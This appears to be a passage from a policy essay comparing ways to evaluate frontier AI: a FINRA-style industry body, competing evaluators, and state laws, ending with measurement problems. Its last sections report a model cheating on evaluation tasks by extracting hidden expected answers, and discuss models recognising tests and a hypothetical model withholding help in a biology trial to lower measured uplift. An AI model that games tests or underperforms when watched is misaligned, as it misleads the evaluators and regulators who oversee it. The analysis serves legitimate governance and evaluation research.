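The idea of using FINRA as a model predates Hassabis's essay. In April, Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition was preventing safety and that the industry should write binding rules under government oversight. Google proposed the same structure in a policy paper in June. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The proposed body would have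 reported to the SEC. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who mocked Amodei's proposed agency, thought the idea better than direct government regulation.

The federal plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support within the Trump administration for a draft executive order. 李, in the Chinese summary *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

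OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* disclosed a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would operate without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by the end of November 2026.

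SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some doubted that the government's testing centre had the resources for the work, and the founders had not agreed how to divide it. Stan reports that they had not set out any enforcement powers.

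| Job | Hassabis's plan, once compulsory | Thomas's design | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | Presumably the body | The body, with the supervisor's approval | Unclear; it would interpret companies' existing commitments |
| Setting the test | The body | The body, with the supervisor's approval | The body |
| Making the finding | The body, with federal help on national security | The body's examiners | Undecided; perhaps outside testers |
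| Ordering the consequence | A model that fails cannot be deployed in the United States; enforcer not named | The body for light sanctions, the supervisor for suspensions and large fines | Not set out |
| Hearing appeals | Not described | The body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court | Not set out |

### Expertise, speed and a common test

Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost $100 million. Several developers could easily share that cost, since Anthropic's framework would start to regulate a developer only when its annual research spending reached $1 billion. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and procedure as a self-regulator, as ARI wants, but observes that Congress has repeatedly given such freedom to self-regulators and never to a direct regulator.

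A standards body needs to work quickly because tests become outdated. One that replaced its tests every quarter would have done so at least once in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this argument, although the newspaper had published a case for abolishing self-regulatory organisations a year earlier. But if supervising officials must approve every rule, the body can change its rules only as fast as those officials approve them.

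Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas argues that a nonprofit board would be better protected from political pressure if only the board could remove its members. The argument has some force after the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, apparently with little regard for technical evaluations. But the protection is incomplete, because the president could still replace the supervisor. It also makes the board less accountable to voters, so it is easier to justify letting a private board write laboratory tests than letting it decide how much risk is acceptable.

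A common test could help almost immediately. Where a dispute is mainly about convention, such as which baseline year to use for biological uplift, SAFA could choose an answer, and its members would have reason to follow it even without the threat of a fine.

Thomas also expects members to support enforcement because each rule costs some companies more than others, and those that can comply cheaply will want their rivals examined. This is plausible, but the uneven costs also give every company a reason to lobby for the rule that hurts its rivals most.

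### Who pays and who sits on the board

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they worry that companies would pay for their own evaluations, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. Giving public members a majority on the board may not be enough to protect its independence. Critics of FINRA describe "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

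Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board by only twelve to ten. If one public governor regularly sided with industry, votes would tie, and if two did, industry would win.

Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each new independent governor would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, because he wants people whom companies respect. But if the body had ten industry governors, as FINRA does, any five of them could block a candidate, and a persistent critic of AI companies might never be approved.

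His answer on funding is stronger. He would charge providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, and the law would set a minimum and maximum rate. No developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution after an unwelcome ruling.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate three functions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions, perhaps including the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. Whoever wrote the definitions would be the arbiter, and the companies would have no financial hold over it. Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the outside funding would come from.

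Supporters of an industry-funded body want each company to commit both funding and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. Companies can now decide with each release what outsiders see. But wide access creates a danger that FINRA never faced, because a body that could examine every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could themselves be state secrets.

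### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics mostly say it is too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply.

FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm in the first year it had this power, although by SLCG's analysis at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may incline it towards a harsh view, and neither complaint shows that a government agency would have done better. But FINRA had a federal supervisor at the time, so having one evidently does not guarantee tough enforcement, and SAFA would start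 without a supervisor.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Whoever defines "frontier" decides which companies bear the cost of review. Thomas would not let the self-regulator make this decision, because established companies would want to draw the boundary to their own advantage. He would start with models trained with at least 10^26 operations and let the supervisor replace that figure with a capability test. SAFA, by contrast, would draw the boundary itself.

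李 reports that some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers with no part in writing its standards. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, an anti-monopoly group, thinks the large laboratories also have a commercial motive. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many of their fears are sincere but points out that cheap open-weight models threaten their business. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months.

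If Mozilla is right, excluding open-weight developers would leave a serious gap. A capability that SAFA's members had agreed to hold back could appear in a downloadable model about four months later, and nobody could withdraw it. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, though they could come under its standards later. Hassabis's plan would cover open models from the start and give their developers a voice on the board.

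Thomas would let American companies deploy a foreign open-weight model only if the supervisor had tested and registered it. Public money would pay for the first test, which would spare small developers some of the cost. The deployer would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. He admits that determined individuals would evade these rules and expects the rules to work mainly on businesses.

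### The antitrust question

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell or when. A shared threshold might be such an agreement, since three companies that agree to hold back any model above 20 points of uplift have agreed to delay products.

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation at once. He was giving a personal opinion and named no company. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying such companies want barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane,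 saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

Amodei described the request as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Several current and former antitrust officials think existing law permits real cooperation on safety. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement may not cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view on a planned collaboration before they begin.

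SAFA could therefore probably agree on a laboratory test, a baseline year or an incident reporting form without much legal risk. It is less clear that it could safely agree on a binding threshold, and even less clear for a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether the law should give such agreements special protection.

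### What goes missing without a supervisor

Congress could resolve much of this with a statute that creates a supervised body and gives its members an antitrust exception for safety work, as Thomas proposes. SAFA would lack such a statute, as well as several other things that make FINRA more than a voluntary association.

An industry-funded body could not make any company join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers each company to answer for its own products. In the earlier example of five developers, two holdouts removed more than half of the arbiter's benefit.

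SAFA's members could also leave. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses the right to operate as a brokerage, but Heron's developer could quit SAFA and release Heron days later. Customers or insurers might then refuse to deal with the developer, though none has promised to.

SAFA would also have no one pressing it to keep working. Thomas thinks an unsupervised self-regulator will write one acceptable set of rules and stop. The supervisor he proposes could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the self-regulator's response was inadequate. It could also punish the self-regulator for failing to enforce its rules.

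Voluntary membership would let SAFA avoid a constitutional difficulty, because its rules would have no legal force. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, and Thomas accepts that a private body's rules cannot have legal force unless the government approves them.

Thomas suggests a halfway stage that would not need a new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government's testing centre would approve the resulting standards. Companies could still refuse to meet them, but federal agencies would buy AI only from those that did.

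Anthropic has meanwhile kept pressing for public powers that SAFA lacks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft the company has shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and warn it of certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it could foresee severe harm in the near future from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Severe harm means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. As Baker Botts summarizes it, the draft doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, so the judge would have to set that part of the threshold.

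## The case for several evaluators and no final arbiter

Either a government agency or an industry body could lead every developer into the same error. Some writers on regulation therefore want several evaluators to check AI models, with none having the final say. California, New York and Illinois have begun to try versions of this.

### What rival evaluators can catch

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, had hired only one evaluator, whose novices practised with the model for an hour. A second evaluator that gave its novices six weeks might have measured an uplift of 30 percentage points instead of 17. A one-hour trial could not have revealed that difference, however carefully it was run.

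Rival evaluators only help if somebody acts on their findings, and a lot depends on how. In an invented example, three evaluators work independently, each with a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model.

| Rule for release | Dangerous model gets through | Harmless model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 30% | 10% |
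| Any one of three can hold the model back | 3% | 27% |
| The majority of three decides | 22% | 3% |
| The developer needs a pass from only one of three | 66% | 0.1% |

Three evaluators are much safer than one if any of them can hold a model back, but this rule also delays more than a quarter of harmless models. If the developer can pick the verdict it likes best, three are far worse than one. So even without a final arbiter, somebody has to choose how to combine the verdicts.

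Having several evaluators can also limit the damage from capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A developer that wins over a single arbiter weakens the rules for everyone. If five evaluators each examine a fifth of the developers, winning over one of them affects only that fifth. But this requires someone other than the developers to assign the evaluators, because developers would most want to hire the captured one.

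Another argument is that different rules in different places show which ones work. Its best-known statement is Justice Brandeis's in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, a case about a licence requirement for ice makers. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A state can safely experiment with AI audits or with an unusually strict threshold, but not with a lax one, because a model released in one state can harm people in all the others.

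### Regulatory markets

The most developed design for competing evaluators comes from Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the boycott model described earlier, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Government sets the outcomes it wants, as metrics or principles. In banking, for example, it could set a minimum level of consumer access to credit.
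2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as private regulators. Each must show that its approach achieves the outcomes.
3. Government licenses several regulators in each field and requires every developer to hire one.
4. The private regulator turns the outcomes into technical requirements and checks that its clients meet them.
5. Government oversees the private regulators and can withdraw their licences.

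For Heron, government might set the limit at 0.01 expected biological attacks a year. One private regulator might require a laboratory trial and a threshold of 20 points. Another might skip the trial and make the developer filter and monitor every biology request. If both kept the risk below the limit, the developer could hire either one. Government would have final authority over the tolerable risk, but no single body would decide which test every developer must use.

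The obvious danger is that developers will hire the laxest regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would not compete on quality, because they all have to achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences. This works where government can observe the outcomes, as it can with access to credit. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one regulator keeps its clients' combined risk at 0.01 attacks a year and another lets it rise to 0.1. The chance of ten years without an attack is

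e^(−0.1) = 90 per cent under the careful regulator, and
e^(−1) = 37 per cent under the lax one.

A lax regulator would have a good chance of keeping a clean record for a decade. To catch it sooner, the government would have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

How government pays the private regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory model of these markets, warns against rewarding them only for catching unsafe developers. Developers learn to behave when their regulator is vigilant, so a vigilant regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and stops making the effort. The recommended alternative is to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. In a simplified version, careful inspection costs a regulator *c*, government pays it *P*, and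 government discovers a careless regulator's failures with probability *q*. Being careful pays if

*q* × *P* > *c*.

If the payment is four times the cost of careful inspection, government has to discover more than a quarter of the failures. It can rely on private regulators, but it still has to check some of their work.

Evaluators already feel some of this commercial pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a related scheme, suggests requiring private regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping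 recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

Stopping developers from choosing their own verifiers would be more direct. ARI would let developers hire accredited verifiers but would eventually add audits by government-assigned verifiers, one for each field of risk. A developer could still hire a friendly firm, but it would also have to satisfy a verifier it had not chosen.

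### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies make decisions about overlapping problems and adjust to one another. Her research in the 1970s on American police found that small and medium-sized forces often patrolled at least as well as large ones, which challenged the common view that merging small forces would improve them. Crime laboratories, however, did benefit from scale.

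In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without privatising them or handing them to the state. Those that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and users who could help change the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Users could resolve disputes at little expense. Outside governments respected the community's right to organise itself, and large systems were built up in layers from smaller ones.

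AI developers meet few of these conditions. Outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies, penalties are uncertain, and there is no easy way to resolve a dispute about a threshold. The people who bear most of the risk have almost no say in changing the rules. A village that mismanages its irrigation loses its own harvest and can usually try again next year, but a developer that misjudges a biological threshold may cause an epidemic among people who never used its model.

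Ostrom's work is also a weaker argument against arbiters than it first appears. Under her condition about disputes, someone must be able to settle each one, even if many bodies write the rules. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she supported local and national action without waiting for a global treaty, but she listed problems with this approach: activity moves to places with weaker rules, policies conflict, certifiers do poor work, and some participants game the system or free-ride on others' efforts. All of these could happen with AI evaluation.

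### Broad duties before detailed rules

A more cautious argument is that it is too early to have an arbiter. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares legal principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, with rules, such as a requirement that developers follow a particular protocol to test for dangerous capabilities. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

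They recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers complied, and urgently building up the regulators' own capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice depended on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are still at an early stage;
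- developers are best placed to invent better practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues wrote that more rules might be preferable if some of these are wrong. Since 2024, several have come to hold better in some areas than in others. AISI has now used one cyberattack test on models from different companies, which strengthens the case for a specific rule on cyber testing. Biology still has no adequate test, so the original advice seems right there. Schuett and colleagues expected the right level of detail to differ between requirements, so they could accept both conclusions.

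Their argument supports delaying an arbiter more than doing without one. Regulators would also have a hard job in the meantime. An official deciding whether Heron is "safe and secure" would have no 20-point threshold to apply, and would need enough expertise to argue with the people who built it.

### The trial in three American states

State legislatures have mostly followed this approach. They require developers to have safety frameworks but do not dictate the thresholds inside them.

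| Law | Who defines the threshold | Who audits | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No independent audit required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | No independent audit required | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor, every year | In force from January 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody; verifiers propose their own metrics | State-designated verifiers, if a developer chooses to hire one | Designation criteria due by May 2027 |
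| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors may do audits required for compliance with state law | Ban on unregistered auditors from January 2029 |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must review their frameworks every year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act through a new AI unit, which was still hiring lawyers in November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement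 Activity From States* (2026).

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation because it does not, on its face, let Illinois judge which models are good or bad. A developer with a lax threshold could therefore pass its audit by faithfully applying that threshold. If Heron's framework had set the level at 40 points, an auditor would only have needed to confirm that 17 was below 40.

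SB 813 was originally much closer to Hadfield and Clark's market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models and withdraw certificates. A developer sued over a certified model would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity.

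The final law has no such presumption. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Verifiers may take money from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. California has created the sellers in a regulatory market, but developers don't have to hire a verifier. Their incentive to hire one is a possible advantage in court, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that nobody yet knows exactly what the wording means.

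According to Mondaq, AB 1405's independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but a firm that depends on repeat business can follow them all and still be reluctant to annoy its client.

### What the states can learn

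Two think-tank reports from autumn 2026 defend the states' starting point. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma about evidence. A government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government ways to check it.

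Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. ARI warned more bluntly a year earlier, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Both reports make a good case for disclosure as a way to learn, but a developer needs more than disclosure to know what to do when two evaluators disagree.

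Comparing the states is also less informative than it looks. All three leave thresholds to developers, so the comparison cannot show whether 10 points of uplift is a better threshold than 20. Their audit rules differ, but the same few companies operate in all three states. A company that improves its testing to satisfy an Illinois auditor will probably use the improved tests everywhere, so California's results will improve too. The most useful evidence may come from Illinois, where researchers could compare what companies reported before the audits with what the auditors found.

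In November, a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, helped produce recommendations for new California legislation. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for everyone. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the panel wants the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one.

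This is Hadfield and Clark's design, except that the buyer may not get to choose the verifier. If two verifiers turned the same standard into tests that gave opposite results for Heron, the state would have to decide whether to tolerate both. If it picked one, it would become an arbiter within California. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them, and Congress could pre-empt whatever they pass.

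### Duplicated costs and conflicting verdicts

Critics say that several authorities will make developers pay for the same work several times. Defenders of the state laws reply that the laws overlap enough for one set of documents to satisfy most of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, calls the three state laws a de facto national framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard.

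SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept equivalent audits prepared for other purposes, as far as practicable. Mondaq cautions that someone must still check where an earlier audit falls short of the state's requirements. But the cost of separate audits seems manageable. Three audits at an assumed $2 million each would take at most 1.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning over $500 million. Skilled evaluators and time with an unreleased model are probably scarcer than money.

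Conflicting verdicts are harder to defend. Supporters of multiple evaluators can reasonably answer that a disagreement is a warning, and that a single evaluator would have hidden the uncertainty without reducing it. This argument is persuasive when the evaluators used comparable methods, but if they measured uplift from different baseline years, their disagreement is weak evidence about the model. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to AB 1405, warning that a registry of auditors without clear standards would produce audits of inconsistent quality and breed distrust.

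Having several evaluators is compatible with wanting them to measure the same thing, and many evaluators do want common standards. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

### One test, several thresholds

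A middle position is to share the evaluation standard and let each government or developer choose its own threshold. One body would set the laboratory step, the sample size and the treatment of the margin of error. Because it would not set the thresholds, it would not be an arbiter as defined here. Several evaluators would run the test, and anyone could compare their results. The police forces Ostrom studied divided their work in a similar way, sharing crime laboratories but patrolling separately.

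Suppose one state tolerates 0.01 expected attacks a year from Heron and another tolerates half as many. With the same risk model, the first state's threshold is 20 points, as before, and the second's is

0.005 ÷ (5 × 0.01) = 0.10, or 10 points.

Heron's measured uplift of 17 points would trigger safeguards in the stricter state but not in the other. The two states would agree on Heron's trial result but disagree about how much danger to accept, and voters in each could see what their officials had chosen. AISI's cyber test already reveals a similar difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

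The arrangement does not protect the stricter state from a model that the other state releases, especially if anyone can download the weights. A shared minimum standard would give that stricter state some protection.

A shared test also brings back the problem of common error, because one badly chosen laboratory step would make every threshold misleading. Some evaluators should therefore keep the time and access to run their own tests, and the body should have to respond publicly when their results differ from those of the shared test. The body could also leave some of the most important choices to governments. For example, it could require results for novices with one hour of practice and for novices with forty, and let each government decide which kind of attacker it is more worried about.

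## Whether the measurements are good enough to settle

Every arrangement described so far needs a test whose results people can trust. An arbiter's ruling can immediately settle how to score a test, but the arbiter would be guessing on questions of fact that nobody can yet answer.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

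The result depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law set a capability threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. An arbiter could quickly pick a method, and developers would then know which figure applied.

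The body should still choose its rule for scoring cheating with care. Counting cheating as failure lowers the score of a model that cheats often, even if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore benefit from a model that cheats. A better rule might require evaluators to fix the bugs that allow cheating, run the tasks again, and treat the model as above the threshold if cheating still spoils too many of them.

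No scoring rule would make the figure precise. Even with METR's standard method, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on METR's judgement than on the test. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

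### Which software to test with

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results with two harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its task and pass on its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

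The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the first.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings its customers use, while ARC Prize wants one simple interface for every company so that the scores are comparable. ARC Prize now publishes both results. This is fair to both sides, but readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage did this, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent beside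 GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a cyberattack test involves the same choice between a standard harness and the settings that produce the highest score. Attackers will use whatever software works best, so a safety threshold should apply to the highest score that a plausible attacker could obtain. For comparing companies, the standard harness is better. An arbiter could adopt both rules now, but it would need developers' help to find the best settings. OpenAI volunteered its settings when a high score was good publicity, but a developer hoping to stay below a threshold would have a reason to withhold its own.

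### Nine successes in a biology laboratory

A ruling cannot establish how much AI models help novices with dangerous biology. The best public evidence is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether models help novices do practical laboratory work of this kind.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on a series of laboratory tasks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The study's main question was how many participants would complete three core tasks, which together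 stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), and five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

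Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without, and a greater share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical analysis, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

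With success rates this low, whether this trial would clear a model depends on the unit. In percentage points, the measured uplift is −1.4, with an interval from about −10 to +7. Even the upper end is far below the 20-point threshold for Heron, the invented model from earlier. As a ratio, the upper end is 2.62, above the trigger of 2 that Anthropic used in its own trials. An arbiter could make either unit official, but that choice would decide the case.

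A larger trial of the same kind would not show the worst case. Hong and colleagues caution that newer models, more practised users and specialised tools could increase the help people get. But their participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to set up. They also observe that nobody agrees on how much uplift would be meaningful.

### Models that recognise a test

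Some models can tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing 12 models a mix of records from tests and from real use and asking which was which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

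This measurement also depends on choices of method. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of real-use records was due to which AI model had produced the record, and that changing the source model could change the models' ranking. They also tested only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would notice unprompted or behave differently as a result.

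Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which artificially raising or lowering this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators who only read its written reasoning will miss some cases. AISI measures awareness in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) by watching for unprompted signs and by asking the model directly.

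To see how this could mislead an arbiter, imagine that Heron's true uplift is 25 points, but that it recognises the trial with one novice in three and gives them no useful help. The measured uplift would be

25 × 2/3 ≈ 17 points,

the figure Heron's developer reported. Recruiting more novices would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Nobody has shown that a model has done this in a biology trial, but the result would look the same if it had.

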